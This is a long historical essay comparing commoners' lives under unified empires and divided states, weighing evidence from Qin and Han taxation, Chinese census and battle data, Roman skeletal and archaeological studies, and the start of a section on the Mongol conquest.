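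The best-known case is the transfer of 120,000 wealthy households to the capital in 221 BCE. The historian Derk Bodde distrusted this figure because it is round and a multiple of six, a number Qin treated as special. Korolkov and Hein (2020), in *State-Induced Migration and the Creation of State Spaces in Early Chinese Empires*, share some of his doubts but still think the move was extraordinarily large and may have involved well over 100,000 households. Most of those families belonged to the defeated elites, while the frontier settlements affected ordinary people more.

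All this suggests that Qin redirected its system of wartime mobilisation, using the registers it had built for fighting its neighbours to find builders, settlers and garrison troops. Commoners in the conquered east no longer had to fear attack by Qin's army, but its officials could now send them away from home.

### Can we trust what Han writers wrote about Qin?

The Han emperors owed their throne to a rebellion against Qin, so they benefited from stories that made Qin seem unbearable. The official Jia Yi argued that people would have put up with Qin if the Second Emperor had lowered taxes, opened the granaries and sent convicts home. His history was also advice to the Han court, and making Qin look worse would have made the advice more persuasive.

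We can check one of the charges. The *Hanshu*, a history of the Western Han, claims that Qin took two thirds of the harvest. In the Liye township mentioned above, the 152 households paid 677 *shi* of grain rent in 212 BCE, or about 4.5 *shi* (90 litres) each. Officials had classed 442 of the 5,295 *mu* as tax land, or one twelfth, which fits the rate Jin gives for this newly conquered region. The usual rate was one tenth. Other taxes came on top, and demands may have risen in the chaotic last years of the dynasty, but these are unlikely to have raised the total from about a tenth of the harvest to two thirds.

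The charge of excessive labour is better supported. Excavated documents show that Qin registered, ranked and conscripted its people, at least in some areas, although some scholars used to think that Han historians had exaggerated how closely it controlled them. The philosopher Xunzi also criticised Qin's rule as oppressive before the Han dynasty existed. Qin's own texts are biased in its favour. The emperor's stone inscriptions praise him, and officials may not have obeyed the law that protected peasants in the growing season. Routine lists such as the granary inspection are probably the most trustworthy evidence, because their writers were only trying to account for state property.

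### What changed under the early Han?

The early Han kept much of Qin's machinery and many of its officials. The Zhangjiashan laws, from the dynasty's first decades, were in some ways stricter about registration than Qin's. If someone misreported an age by three years or more, officials shaved off his beard and sideburns. But the Han demanded less grain. The land tax fell from a tenth of the harvest to a fifteenth, and under Emperor Jing (157–141 BCE) to a thirtieth. The Zhangjiashan laws also set aside land for people at every level from marquis down to pardoned convict, whereas a pardon under Qin could mean exile to a conquered city.

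The table lists what one peasant household owed. Most entries follow Jin. The service terms for Qin come from the *Hanshu* and may describe the legal norm better than the practice. "Unknown" means the evidence used here gives no rate.

| Obligation | Qin before 221 BCE | Qin empire, 221–207 BCE | Early Han, 202–141 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | Probably about a tenth of the harvest | A tenth; a twelfth in Dongting | A tenth, then a fifteenth, then a thirtieth |
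| Fodder | Owed, rate unknown | About 0.6 coins per *mu* in one Liye record | Owed on cultivated land only; later cut by about half |
| Household tax | Owed, rate unknown | Owed, rate unknown | Owed, rate unknown |
| Poll tax | Unknown | An early form existed, rate unknown | Usually 120 coins a year per adult man and 20 per child aged 3 to 14 |
| Labour service | One month a year | One month a year, plus levies for large projects | One month a year; women exempt in some periods |
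| Military service | Two years, plus wartime call-ups | Two years, plus frontier wars and garrisons | Two years |
| Age of service | Men registered their ages from 231 BCE; limits unknown | Unknown | From 20 for most commoners; up to 66 for those without rank |

The fall in the grain tax mattered less than it seems. If the average household in the Liye township paid a twelfth of its harvest in tax, it harvested perhaps 53 *shi* a year. A cut to a thirtieth would have saved it 2.7 *shi*, or a little over 50 litres. A month of labour service each year took a twelfth of a man's time. Under the Zhangjiashan age limits, a man without rank who lived to 66 would have owed 46 months of labour and two years of military service, nearly six years in all. The legal requirement stayed at one month a year, so the relief must have come largely from rulers demanding less work beyond it. Jin says that the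 early Han reduced labour service, but there are no figures for the extra levies under either dynasty.

The poll tax also offset some of the gain. A man with two small children owed 160 coins, or twenty days' pay at Qin's rate of eight coins a day (Han coins and wages may have differed). He owed the same however much land he farmed, whereas a lower land tax saved large landholders the most. Lander adds that the early Han deliberately left more of the surplus to local elites, who then had a reason to support the dynasty. Tenants may therefore have paid their landlords as much as earlier generations had paid the state.

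Unification did not automatically lower taxes. After unifying China, Qin kept taxing and conscripting people as if it were still fighting for survival. The early Han rulers demanded less, partly because they had seen Qin fall. When Emperor Wu (141–87 BCE) ran short of money, he taxed merchants' property and imposed state monopolies on salt and iron, though the land tax stayed low for most of the dynasty.

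When a person was born also made a great difference. A peasant born in 250 BCE would have been 20 when Qin's final conquests began, 29 at unification, 40 when the First Emperor died and the empire began to collapse, and 48 when the Han took power. If he gained anything from the empire, it came late in life, so the case for unification is very weak for him. Someone born in 180 BCE could have spent most of his adult life under low taxes without ever seeing a foreign army, and for him early Han rule looks clearly better than the Warring States.

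### What did people eat?

Bones could in principle show whether commoners were better nourished under the Han. For the earlier period, Ma and colleagues compile isotope results for 39 people from two Eastern Zhou cemeteries (770–221 BCE) in Shaanxi, Qin's home region. The carbon values suggest that these people lived mainly on millet.

*Raising girls and boys in early China* traced individual diets in the same era by comparing thin sections of teeth, each formed at a different age, with bone from the same skeleton. Girls and boys differed in weaning and childhood diet, so a village average would hide differences within families. The study includes only people who reached adulthood, so it leaves out children who starved or died of disease. Neither study compares height or signs of illness before and after unification, so neither can show whether lower Han taxes left children better fed.

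## Did China's population fare better in unity or in division?

After the Qin and Han unification, China broke apart and reunited several times over the next two thousand years, so historians can compare unity with division more than once in the same place. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) report in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years from 0 to 1800. Rival states shared it for the other 800 years or so.

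The official population figures plunge after the Han dynasty falls and again when rebels nearly destroy the Tang. These drops are unreliable evidence that people fared better under unity, because the figures record only the registered population, and officials lost track of people in those years.

### The official counts

Deng's *Fact or Fiction?* (2003) takes most of the totals below from a modern compilation of official records. The third-century figure comes from Ko and colleagues. The two Tang totals appear in a 2011 blog post, *steven pinker and an lushan revolt*, about their use as evidence for a death toll. The last column follows Deng's account of the tax systems, except for the third century.

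| Date | Registered people (millions) | Source | Whom officials registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, 2 CE | 59.6 | Deng | People, for a head tax; landowners, for a land tax |
| After the Three Kingdoms, late third century | About 7 | Ko and colleagues | People still on the official registers |
| Sui, 609 | 46.0 | Deng | People of taxable age, households and landowners, each for a separate tax |
| Tang, 753 | 52.9 | *steven pinker and an lushan revolt* | Households and landowners |
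| Tang, 764 | 16.9 | *steven pinker and an lushan revolt* | The same, where the court still had control |
| Song, about 1006 | 42.8 | Deng | People, for a head tax; landowners, for a land tax |
| Song, about 1110 | 120.5 | Deng | The same, though this may not be a raw count |
| Ming, about 1381 | 60.0 | Deng | The same |
| Ming, about 1602 | 56.3 | Deng | The same |
| Qing, about 1753 | 102.8 | Deng | Landowners, for a land tax that had absorbed the head tax |
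| Qing, about 1812 | 361.7 | Deng | The same |

Some of these changes are too fast for births and deaths to explain. The Song total nearly triples in a century, which would take growth of 1 percent a year. The Qing total grows by 2.1 percent a year between 1753 and 1812. By then the government had folded the head tax into the land tax, so a family could report another son without paying more tax. The Ming total falls slightly over two centuries of unity, while one set of modern estimates has the population rising from 68 million to 160 million. Depending on the figures used, one could argue that Ming unity made the population stagnate or made it more than double.

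Deng thinks modern scholars have been too quick to discard the official counts. Officials' promotions depended on good censuses, and under the Tang a neighbourhood warden could go to prison for a year for each person who avoided registration. He finds it inconceivable that later dynasties missed up to 77 percent of their people, as some estimates imply. His argument is reasonable for a working government but much weaker for a civil war, when there may have been nobody to punish the warden.

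### How many people did the An Lushan rebellion kill?

In December 755 the frontier general An Lushan marched on the Tang capitals, beginning a war that lasted until 763. The Tang census counted 36 million fewer people in 764 than in 753. Matthew White, a librarian who compiles death tolls, took this difference as his estimate of the dead, and the psychologist Steven Pinker relied on it when he called the rebellion the greatest calamity in human history. The China Project's *The end of China's golden age* calls that claim controversial because it rests on disputed census records. The blog post objects that none of White's figures seem to come from specialists on China. White later cut his estimate to 13 million.

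The missing included families who had fled or gone unregistered, as well as whole provinces that no longer reported to the court. After the war, military governors in places such as Hebei largely ran their own affairs. According to Samurai Archives' *An Lushan Rebellion*, a page on a hobby wiki, the court's census covered nine million households in 755 but only two million in 760, and its tax revenue fell to a third. Dividing the totals in the table by these numbers gives almost six people per household before the rebellion and more than eight after it. Refugees may have crowded in with relatives, or the counts of 760 and 764 may have covered different areas.

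Any estimate of how many of the missing 36 million people died depends mostly on what share of the survivors officials registered. If a quarter of the registered population had lived in provinces that stopped reporting, the remaining provinces had 39.7 million people before the war. If the 16.9 million people registered there afterward were three quarters of the survivors, 22.5 million had survived there. Assuming the same share of people died everywhere, the whole empire lost about 23 million. If officials registered only half the survivors, the empire lost about 8 million. White's figure of 13 million would require them to have registered about 57 percent.

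Nobody knows what share of the population Tang officials registered in 764, but evidence from the third century suggests it could have been low. As the Han collapsed, the registered population fell from more than 50 million to 7 million. The historian Cao puts the actual population in the late third century at 23 million, which would mean officials had listed only three people in ten. If the Tang officials had done no better, their lists would imply that more people were alive than before the rebellion. That can't be right, since the war emptied cities, and the defenders of one besieged town survived by eating human flesh. White's lower figure is better because it doesn't treat everyone missing from the lists as dead, but the censuses can't confirm it.

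The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 raises the same difficulty. It devastated the provinces along the Yangzi while China was unified under the Qing. Ko and colleagues say recent research supports the high death tolls reported. But Deng, who usually defends the registers, accepts that the Qing lost control of a very large share of the population in the 1850s, so the registers can't confirm those tolls.

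### Did unity mean fewer battles?

Battle counts don't depend on the registers. Chen and Ma (2023), in *States and Wars*, collected 2,471 battles fought between 221 BCE and 1911, mostly from official histories. They classify states as agrarian or nomadic by whether the capital lay south or north of the Great Wall. Of the battles, 990 were between agrarian and nomadic states, 789 were part of civil wars between agrarian states, and 692 were part of rebellions. Civil-war battles averaged 0.21 a year in the first long period of division, after the fall of the Han, compared with 0.13 in the first period of unity.

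This is some evidence that unity reduced fighting among Chinese states, but the data don't record scale or duration, so a skirmish counts as much as the siege of a capital. The totals also don't match other figures Chen and Ma give. They write that wars between agrarian and nomadic states averaged about 60 percent of all warfare, but 990 out of 2,471 is 40 percent. (An average of each century's share could be higher, because a quiet century would count as much as a violent one.) The total of 789 civil-war battles works out to 0.37 a year over the whole period. That is well above the rate they give for either of the first two phases, even though they describe such wars as declining from the tenth century on. Their table of averages implies only about 300 civil-war battles.

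Chen and Ma also list all recorded battles by dynasty, using a slightly larger set. Their list works out to about 0.9 battles a year under Qin and Han, 1.3 in the division that followed, 0.8 under Sui and Tang, and 1.4 in the next division. Both of these unified periods had lower rates than the divisions that followed them, but the longest stretch of unity, under the Yuan, Ming and Qing, had the highest rate, at 1.8. Over the two thousand years, the averages are almost equal, at 1.3 for unity and 1.35 for division. Better records probably inflate the figure for the later dynasties, though it is hard to know by how much.

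The timing of the violence may matter more than the average. Rebellions were rare in periods of unity, averaging 0.32 battles a year, but there were about five battles a year in the 1550s and the 1850s.

### Why an empire might grow faster and fall harder

Ko and colleagues built a model that could explain such long calms and sudden disasters. It represents a region as a line with people spread evenly along it. Nomads threaten one end and can do less damage further from it. Each ruler chooses a capital and pays for an army, which weakens with distance from the capital. Rulers want as much revenue as possible after military costs, but they face a revolution if they leave too many people unprotected.

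An emperor who rules the whole line has no rival to fight, so he pays for just enough protection to prevent a revolution. He puts his capital near the dangerous end and leaves the people between it and the frontier exposed. Chang'an and Beijing fit this pattern, since both lay towards the steppe and together they served as the capital for 84 percent of the years of unified rule. The emperor can also keep exposed people from rebelling by lowering their taxes, which may cost him less than hiring more soldiers.

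In the model, two kings who share the line have to arm against each other even when no nomads come. Their armies are a waste in peacetime but can also resist an invader, so more people may be safe than under the emperor. The kings' subjects are already protected well enough not to revolt, so the kings have no reason to lower taxes. Families have more children when they keep more of their income, so the empire's lower taxes make its population grow faster in peacetime. But an invasion is more likely to shrink the empire's population than that of the two kingdoms.

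Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Everyone produces 100 a year, of which the emperor takes 15 and the rival kings take 20. Without an invasion, people keep 85 under the empire and 80 under the kings. An invasion costs the average subject of the empire 12, because a fifth of them lose 60 each, but it costs the average subject of the kings only 2. With an invasion, people therefore keep an average of 73 under the empire and 78 under the kings. The empire does better on average as long as invasions come in fewer than half of all generations. For the fifth of its subjects who live nearest the steppe, though, an invasion cuts income from 85 to 25.

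The tax prediction fits the eighteenth century well. In 1750 European states collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person and China collected 11.8. That was 27 percent of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6 percent in China. Even Spain in 1700, the lowest of the four countries that Ko and colleagues list separately, took almost three times as much per person as China. But these figures cover only 1700 to 1780, so they can't show that the Han or Tang taxed lightly for the same reason. Qin didn't lower its demands after its rivals were gone, and the revolution came within fifteen years.

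### The comparison with Europe

Ko and colleagues test their prediction about population with estimates from an atlas by McEvedy and Jones, in which China's population swings more widely than Europe's. The difference appears only after about 600, when China was mostly unified and Europe was not. Cao's more detailed series for China drops after the Xin, Han and Sui dynasties fell, during the An Lushan rebellion, during the Jurchen and Mongol invasions from the north, and when the Yuan and Ming fell. After Rome fell, Europe had only one population collapse on that scale, during the Black Death.

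Ko and colleagues also count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, against two in Europe. They take the death tolls from White, so the uncertainty about An Lushan affects this comparison too. The atlas is no more reliable. Deng complains that McEvedy and Jones gave every part of the world the same smooth population curve and used hardly any Chinese sources. Such a curve would hide Chinese collapses, so the real difference from Europe could be larger than it appears in the atlas.

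Even if China's population was less stable, unity may not have been the reason. In the model, a unified China faces one severe threat and a divided Europe faces several milder ones, so some of China's extra losses would come from living next to the steppe. Division might not have helped, because a small state at the exposed end would have only half the region's taxes to pay for its defence, and a severe enough threat would bankrupt it.

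The nomadic threat may even have caused unification. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack in a decade raised the long-run probability of unification by 6 to 8 percentage points. Chen and Ma also find that wars with nomads led to fewer and larger agrarian states. If invaders killed people and also pushed the survivors to unify, periods of unity would tend to coincide with heavy losses that unity did not cause.

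### Should unity be charged with its collapses?

Anyone deciding whether an empire is worth having at all should count the risk of collapse against it, because no Chinese dynasty provided peace without that risk. A defender of empire could argue that people who die in a collapse are victims of division, since the killing starts when unity ends. But a unified country has only one government, and if it fails, the frontier army, the courts and the granaries can all fail at once. In a system of several states, the others usually survive when one fails.

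The deaths from these collapses can be averaged over the centuries between them. Cao's series has eight major drops in population between 23 and 1644, or one about every 230 years. If each killed a quarter of the population, as White's figure implies for An Lushan, they would add about one death per thousand people per year. The disputed tally of Qin's wars gives about 1.5 million enemy dead over 120 years. In a population of 20 million, this is 0.6 deaths per thousand per year, not counting Qin's own dead or any civilians who starved. So constant rivalry could easily have been as deadly as unity with its collapses included, but the numbers are too rough to say which was worse.

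Two of the eight drops shouldn't count against unity, because the Jurchen and the Mongols invaded a China already divided among several states. Weather contributed to others. Cold and drought killed the herds of steppe nomads, who then raided farmers for food. The Xin dynasty fell after a costly war with nomads and massive floods on the Yellow River. The evidence on drought is mixed, however. Chen and Ma find more wars between agrarian and nomadic states when northern China was relatively cold but fewer in decades of heavy drought, while an earlier study that Ko and colleagues rely on links drought to more nomadic attacks.

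Disease is even harder to separate from politics. Most people who died in these wars died of illness or hunger, and armies and refugees can spread illness. The fall of the Yuan in 1368 may have reduced the population by up to a quarter. But it came within about twenty years of the Black Death in Europe, and an epidemic could have killed some of the victims under any government.

### Growth in a divided China

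China's population could also grow without unity. If Cao is right that 23 million people were alive in the late third century, the population had doubled by the Sui count of 46 million in 609. It grew by about 0.2 percent a year over a little more than three hundred years, most of which China spent divided. Between 609 and 753, mostly under unified rule, the registered population grew by only 0.1 percent a year. The comparison is loose because the third-century figure is an estimate while the other two come from registers, and because the later period includes the fall of the Sui.

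The Song is the best-known example of prosperity among rivals. From 960 it ruled most of agrarian China but shared the wider region with powerful northern states, first the Liao and later the Jin. The Northern Song (the dynasty up to 1127) fought 1.15 recorded battles a year, nearly twice the Tang rate. Even so, McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population grew from 66 million to 105 million over the eleventh century, and Deng finds no record of a fiscal crisis between 1000 and 1110.

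But the Song was an enormous state. A farmer on the lower Yangzi lived far from the northern frontier, under a government that kept the peace among tens of millions of people, so he had much of the benefit of unity. We can learn little from his case about life in a country split into a dozen warring kingdoms. Having rivals also didn't spare the Song's subjects the kind of disaster that Ko and colleagues associate with empires. The Jurchen took the north in 1127, and the Mongols had conquered the rest by 1279.

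## Did people in the Roman provinces live better under the Roman peace?

Rome offers a better chance than China to compare commoners before, during and after an empire. Archaeologists have measured the bones of more than 10,000 people born in Roman territory between 500 BCE and 750 CE, and have counted farms, shipwrecks and animal bones from the same centuries. The results conflict, since people had sturdier houses, finer tableware and more meat under Roman rule, but human bone lengths declined.

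### Farms, pottery, meat and wages

Jongman and colleagues report that the number of farms and towns in Italy grew from about 300 BCE, and that provinces often saw similar growth after Rome conquered them. In *Rome* (2022), an essay on his blog ACOUP, the historian Bret Devereaux reproduces estimates that between 14 and 164 CE the population grew by 55 percent in Gaul and Germany, 50 percent in Spain and Portugal and 86 percent in north-west Africa, but only 9 percent in Italy. He expects historians to lower these growth rates. By Malthusian reasoning, peace alone could have produced such growth without leaving anyone better fed.

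But people also seem to have owned and eaten more. Potters at La Graufesenque in southern France made tableware that reached Scotland and Libya, and ordinary households could afford some of it. Builders used roof tiles, metal hinges and window glass. In the north-western provinces, the range of fruit and vegetables grew much wider with the Roman conquest and shrank again soon after the empire fell.

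The number of shipwrecks suggests that trade grew too. Known wrecks become rarer from the second century, partly because merchants began to ship liquids in wooden barrels, which rot, instead of clay jars. The number of wrecks carrying stone, which doesn't rot, stays at its first-century level until about 400. Devereaux treats the lead from silver smelting in Greenland's ice as a measure of how much new coin the Romans minted. Lead levels had been low in every record between 2000 and 300 BCE, according to *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* (2020).

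Most of these measures are totals, so they could rise just because the population grew. Twice as many people eating the same diet would leave twice as many animal bones. Animal size is better evidence. The average cow stood 115.5 cm tall before the Romans, 120 cm under them and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. Jongman and colleagues think that Roman livestock may have yielded twice as much meat per animal. That seems too high for cattle, since a cow that is 4 percent taller with the same build is only about 12 percent heavier.

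Wages in Egypt rose as well. Family incomes went from about twice subsistence at the start of the first century to about four times subsistence just before 165, when an epidemic, probably of smallpox, reached the empire. Jongman and colleagues fitted separate trends to wages before and after 175, and the fitted wage drops by about a third at that date. In the Malthusian model, a plague should have raised wages. Perhaps the epidemic disrupted the trade and administration that had kept them high. But there are few data points, and the downward trend after 175 is only weakly significant.

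Higher average consumption could also have gone mostly to the rich. Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, cites a review of 28 premodern states, including Rome, that compared wealth inequality with its theoretical maximum, where one person owns everything above what the rest need to survive. On average, inequality was more than three quarters of that maximum. Devereaux agrees that Rome was terribly unequal but thinks the archaeology shows some improvement even among peasants. Imported pottery in modest homes supports him, though it doesn't show how large the peasants' share was.

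### Why were bones shorter when diets were better?

In the data of Jongman and colleagues, bone-length scores began to fall by the second century BCE and were lowest among people born between 50 and 100 CE. They recovered slowly from the second century CE and rose much faster from the fifth, as the western empire collapsed. The pattern was the same for men and women and in nearly every region. Bones were shortest when population and living standards were near their peak.

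Jongman and colleagues mainly suspect infectious disease. Romans shared baths with the sick, built toilets in their kitchens and ate a fish sauce that spread parasites. Their roads and ships also carried infections between crowded cities.

If disease made people shorter, it must have spread well beyond the large towns. Jongman and colleagues use estimates that put about 8.5 million people in towns of more than 50 hectares, or between 9 and 14 percent of an empire of 60 to 90 million. Even if all those townspeople became much shorter, the average height across the empire would not fall much. But the skeletons may overrepresent towns, which would make the decline look more widespread than it was.

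Another possible explanation is that cremation removed richer, taller people from the sample. Devereaux takes this more seriously than Jongman and colleagues do, because rich and poor ate so differently in every premodern society. Cremation was common roughly when the scores were falling, which partly supports him. But cremation can't explain the rapid rise in scores in the fifth century, because it had declined long before then.

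The sample also covers the empire unevenly. About a third of the skeletons come from two frontier provinces, Britannia and Raetia (the latter mostly in modern Switzerland and southern Germany). The eastern provinces, where Roman rule lasted longest, had roughly a third of the empire's people but provide only about 5 percent of the skeletons, so we know least about them.

### Why do other height studies disagree?

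The economic historians Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten compiled a height series from about 9,500 skeletons from across Europe. Jongman and colleagues report that this series misses the slow improvement from the second to the fifth century and that its rapid rise starts a century later than in their own data. Heights in England seem to contradict both series. In *Heights across the Last 2,000 Years in England*, Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Meera Guntupalli (2018) find that people grew taller under Roman rule and shorter after it. The University of Oxford summary of their research puts the gain at 3 cm and suggests that Roman water supplies, sanitation and a more varied diet were responsible.

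| Series | Skeletons | Under Roman rule | After Roman rule in the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jongman and colleagues, whole empire | Over 10,000 | Lowest for births in 50–100 CE, then a slow rise | Rapid rise from the fifth century |
| Koepke and Baten, Europe | About 9,500, covering 100–1700 CE | No slow rise | Rapid rise about a century later |
| Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, England | About 4,750, covering 200–1800 CE | Men's height rises from 167 to 170 cm between 200 and 410 | Falls in the early Middle Ages |
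| Jongman and colleagues, Britannia only | 1,901 | Flat until 250, a dip until 350, then a rise | Rises until 550, then flat |

The two British series differ less than they seem to. The one by Galofré-Vilà and colleagues begins in 200, more than 150 years after the conquest, so it can't show whether the Romans made Britons taller or shorter than their ancestors. The other covers the conquest and shows no change in height across it. In both, heights rose in the last decades of Roman rule, and according to Oxford's summary they did not fall immediately after 410. The series differ mainly over the following centuries, when immigrants from the continent may have affected the average.

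Methods also matter. Of these three teams, only Jongman and colleagues use bone lengths without converting them to heights. The English series has only three data points for the Roman period, so one unusual cemetery could produce an apparent trend. In 2007 Jongman published a smaller dataset in which thigh bones got longer under the early empire and much shorter in the fifth century. The larger 2019 dataset reversed that result, and Devereaux, who had relied on the earlier one, added a note to his essay saying so.

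### Town and country in Roman Britain

If crowding caused the damage, country people should have suffered less. Pitt (2025), in *Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on England*, tested this on 646 skeletons from 24 sites in southern and central England, 372 from children under three and a half and 274 from women aged 18 to 45. The Iron Age skeletons predate the conquest, and most of the Roman ones date from centuries after it.

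| Share of skeletons affected | Iron Age | Roman countryside | Roman towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with any lesion | 26.0% | 41.0% | 61.5% |
| Women with any lesion | 62.1% | 63.5% | 81.1% |
| Women with signs of vitamin C or D deficiency | 1.1% | 4.3% | 28.8% |
| Women with signs of respiratory infection | 0.9% | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Town women were clearly worse off by these measures than country women, who resembled their Iron Age predecessors. Bone infections were significantly more common among rural Roman children (28.5 percent) than among Iron Age children (15.3 percent). The University of Reading's press summary, *Roman urbanism was bad for Brits health*, claims that Iron Age and Roman health in the countryside did not differ statistically, but that is true only of the women.

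Most Britons lived in the countryside, so the town figures should count for less overall. If one woman in ten lived in a town, 65 percent of women in Roman England would have had lesions, barely more than the 62 percent in the Iron Age. For children, the same calculation gives 43 percent, compared with 26 percent in the Iron Age. By this evidence, Roman rule may have harmed children generally, but it harmed women mostly in towns.

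The most dramatic result is weaker than it looks. Pitt reports that growth had faltered in 3 percent of Iron Age children, 25 percent of rural Roman children and 52 percent of urban ones. But 60 of the 65 Iron Age children measured for growth had died before six months, and no baby that young showed faltering in any group. Among children aged six months or more, growth had faltered in 2 out of 5 from the Iron Age, 13 out of 20 from the Roman countryside and 14 out of 19 from Roman towns. The order is the same, but five Iron Age children are too few to show how large the difference was. If the Iron Age sample as a whole was younger, that could also exaggerate the difference in lesions, because a baby who dies at birth has had little time to develop them.

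Pitt suggests that lead made urban health worse. Towns used lead in water pipes, tableware and cookware, and Romans consumed it in wine and medicine. Infants absorb up to twice as much lead as adults, and it can contribute to nutritional deficiencies. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025) counts Roman mining and use of lead as the first of three major episodes of exposure in history. So the lead in Greenland's ice, which Devereaux uses as a sign of prosperity, may also be a sign of harm. But Pitt looked for lesions and did not measure lead in these skeletons, so lead is only a possible cause of the worse health in towns.

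### How peaceful was the Roman peace?

The provinces came under Roman rule through wars of conquest that could be devastating. The Greek biographer Plutarch claimed that Julius Caesar's army killed a million people in Gaul in the 50s BCE and captured another million. Devereaux reproduces estimates that imply Gaul and Germany together had about 5.8 million people in 14 CE. If the population was similar in Caesar's time, Plutarch's figures would mean that his army killed or captured about one person in three. Plutarch was writing some 150 years later and his numbers are suspiciously round, but even a tenth of his total would be 200,000 people. Many of them would be missing from the cemeteries of Roman Gaul because they died on battlefields or as slaves elsewhere.

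Roman prosperity gave people a reason to own slaves. The price slaves paid for their freedom at Delphi doubled between the early second century and the late first century BCE. Roman wars brought in many captives over this period, which should have lowered prices, so Jongman and colleagues conclude that demand for slaves grew even faster than supply. When free labour was expensive, owners saved more by forcing people to work, so the high wages that benefited free workers also made slavery more profitable. Kemp, drawing on Scheidel, adds that public crucifixions and armed men rounding up women to sell were normal sights at Rome's height.

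Settled rule made many people safer. Rome suppressed piracy, greatly reduced large-scale war at sea and kept most of its army on the frontiers. But some provinces rebelled. Boudica led a rising in Britain in 60 or 61, and Judaea revolted in 66 and again in 132. Eastern skeletons from the middle of the first century have short bones, which Jongman and colleagues tentatively connect with the first Jewish revolt. The sample is too small to establish this, but an empire-wide average can hide a catastrophe in one province.

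From 235, rival emperors fought each other for half a century. Devereaux thinks even these civil wars were less destructive than the constant warfare before and after Roman rule, because they usually affected only part of the empire. That is plausible for a farmer in a quiet province, but it is a historian's judgement made without a count of deaths.

### Did commoners gain when Rome fell?

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of state collapse from prehistory on, Kemp argues that commoners often gained when states collapsed. Once tax collection stopped, people could keep more grain and raise more animals, which gave them more protein. Those who left the cities were exposed to less disease. Collapse also destroyed the fortunes of the rich, and where many people had died or left, those who stayed could bargain for better pay. According to *The decline and fall of the Roman empire was a spur…to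 progress*, Scheidel has similarly argued that the fall of the ruling class freed workers from exploitation and let them eat better and grow taller.

Kemp claims that people in Italy were 8 cm shorter under the empire than they might have been if an earlier rise in height had continued. The 8 cm is the gap between actual heights and an extrapolated trend, not a measured drop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italian men averaged 162 cm in 700 BCE and 166 cm in 300 BCE, a gain of 1 cm a century. Continuing that trend to 300 CE gives 172 cm. If men then averaged 168 cm, they were 4 cm shorter than the trend implied but still taller than their ancestors. Continuing the same trend to the present would give 189 cm, so the rise had to stop at some point even without an empire.

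The decline in Jongman and colleagues' scores is better evidence for Kemp, because the scores come from real skeletons from different periods. Kemp also points out that people outside the empire were taller than those inside, but that could reflect diet rather than freedom from Rome. The Guardian's *Cows are key to 2,500 years of human progress* reports a study of almost 20,000 people that found that nutrition worsened under the Romans and improved afterwards, and that milk consumption was the main influence on height. Northern peoples may have been taller because they kept more cattle.

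Devereaux looks mainly at the archaeology and calls the fall of Rome "an unmitigated disaster" for living conditions. In his view, Roman peace and a common currency let farmers grow what suited their land and trade for the rest. They produced more per person and could afford more draft animals and manure. Once war and political division disrupted trade, families had to grow a bit of everything again, and their output fell. The land could no longer support as many people, so the population shrank over decades as badly fed mothers and babies died. By contrast, the Black Death killed people without making the land less productive, so its survivors had more to eat.

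The two accounts also disagree about what happened to the missing people. The city of Rome shrank from about a million inhabitants to about 30,000, and Kemp thinks most people left rather than died. He cites Syria's recent civil war, which displaced about 20 times as many people as it killed. If Romans had moved to the countryside, there should have been more farms there, but the number of rural sites in much of the West fell by half or more, and one survey near Rome found a drop of three quarters. Some of this decline must be an illusion, because later villagers built in wood and used less pottery. Devereaux accepts this but thinks the decline is too large and consistent for those changes to explain all of it.

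The skeletal evidence is hard to reconcile with Devereaux's account. If children were going hungry across the West in the fifth century, those who survived should have grown up shorter, but the scores of Jongman and colleagues rise fastest from that century on. Less disease could have outweighed worse food, or the poorest and shortest children could have died before adulthood. The dating is also too imprecise to rule out a few terrible decades. Kemp and Devereaux may be describing different generations, since people who lived through the collapse could have gone hungry and their great-grandchildren could still have had more land and fewer infections. That later improvement would be partly a survivor effect, which Kemp lists among the causes.

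In *Modelling Health during Societal Collapse*, Quade and Gowland examined 269 skeletons from Gaul to see whether health worsened as Roman rule ended. They expected it to, because health declined when the Soviet Union collapsed. But stunting was more common among children from the Roman period (10 of 13) than among those from the later period (12 of 30). Men's thigh bones were also 1.8 cm longer on average in late antique northern Gaul than in the Roman sample. However, all the Roman skeletons came from the south, where men's average thigh length did not change. The Roman sites were also urban or suburban, while the later ones included villages, so the difference in stunting may simply be one between town and country.

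Quade and Gowland also considered whether the collapse had killed off the shortest people. They rejected this because the shortest quarter of adults had thigh bones of similar length in every group, and the later groups differed mainly in having more tall people. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other survivor effect, in which the living eat better because there are fewer of them.

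The Soviet case shows that collapse can badly hurt ordinary people. Male life expectancy in Russia fell from 64 to 57 years between 1990 and 1994, and the share of children under two with stunted growth rose from 6.9 to 12.8 percent in a single year. Native Siberians suffered especially because the Soviet government's shipments of food and medicine to them stopped. Kemp allows for such cases by contrasting Somalia, where he says most measures of welfare improved after the state collapsed in 1991, with Denmark, where a collapse would be terrible because people depend on what the state provides. *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the economist Paul Seabright's review of Kemp's book, similarly distinguishes a change of elites from a collapse in which ordinary people face starvation or massacre. In the Roman West, the people who depended most directly on the state were probably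 the poor of the capital, many of whom had to leave when their free grain stopped coming.

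## Did the Mongol peace make up for the Mongol conquest?

The Mongols built a larger empire than Rome's in about seventy years, while Rome's took centuries. Genghis Khan united the tribes of the steppe north of China in 1206. By 1279 he and his descendants had conquered China, Central Asia, Iran and the Rus lands, in what are now Russia and Ukraine. Many historians call the calmer period that followed the Pax Mongolica, or Mongol peace, because merchants and envoys could travel between the Black Sea and China. Its admirers have to weigh it against a conquest that, by the usual estimates, killed 30 to 60 million people.

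### Where do the death tolls come from?

The Wikipedia article *Destruction under the Mongol Empire* traces the common range of 40 to 60 million deaths to McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas. White's total of 40 million, which Pinker repeated, is at the bottom of that range.

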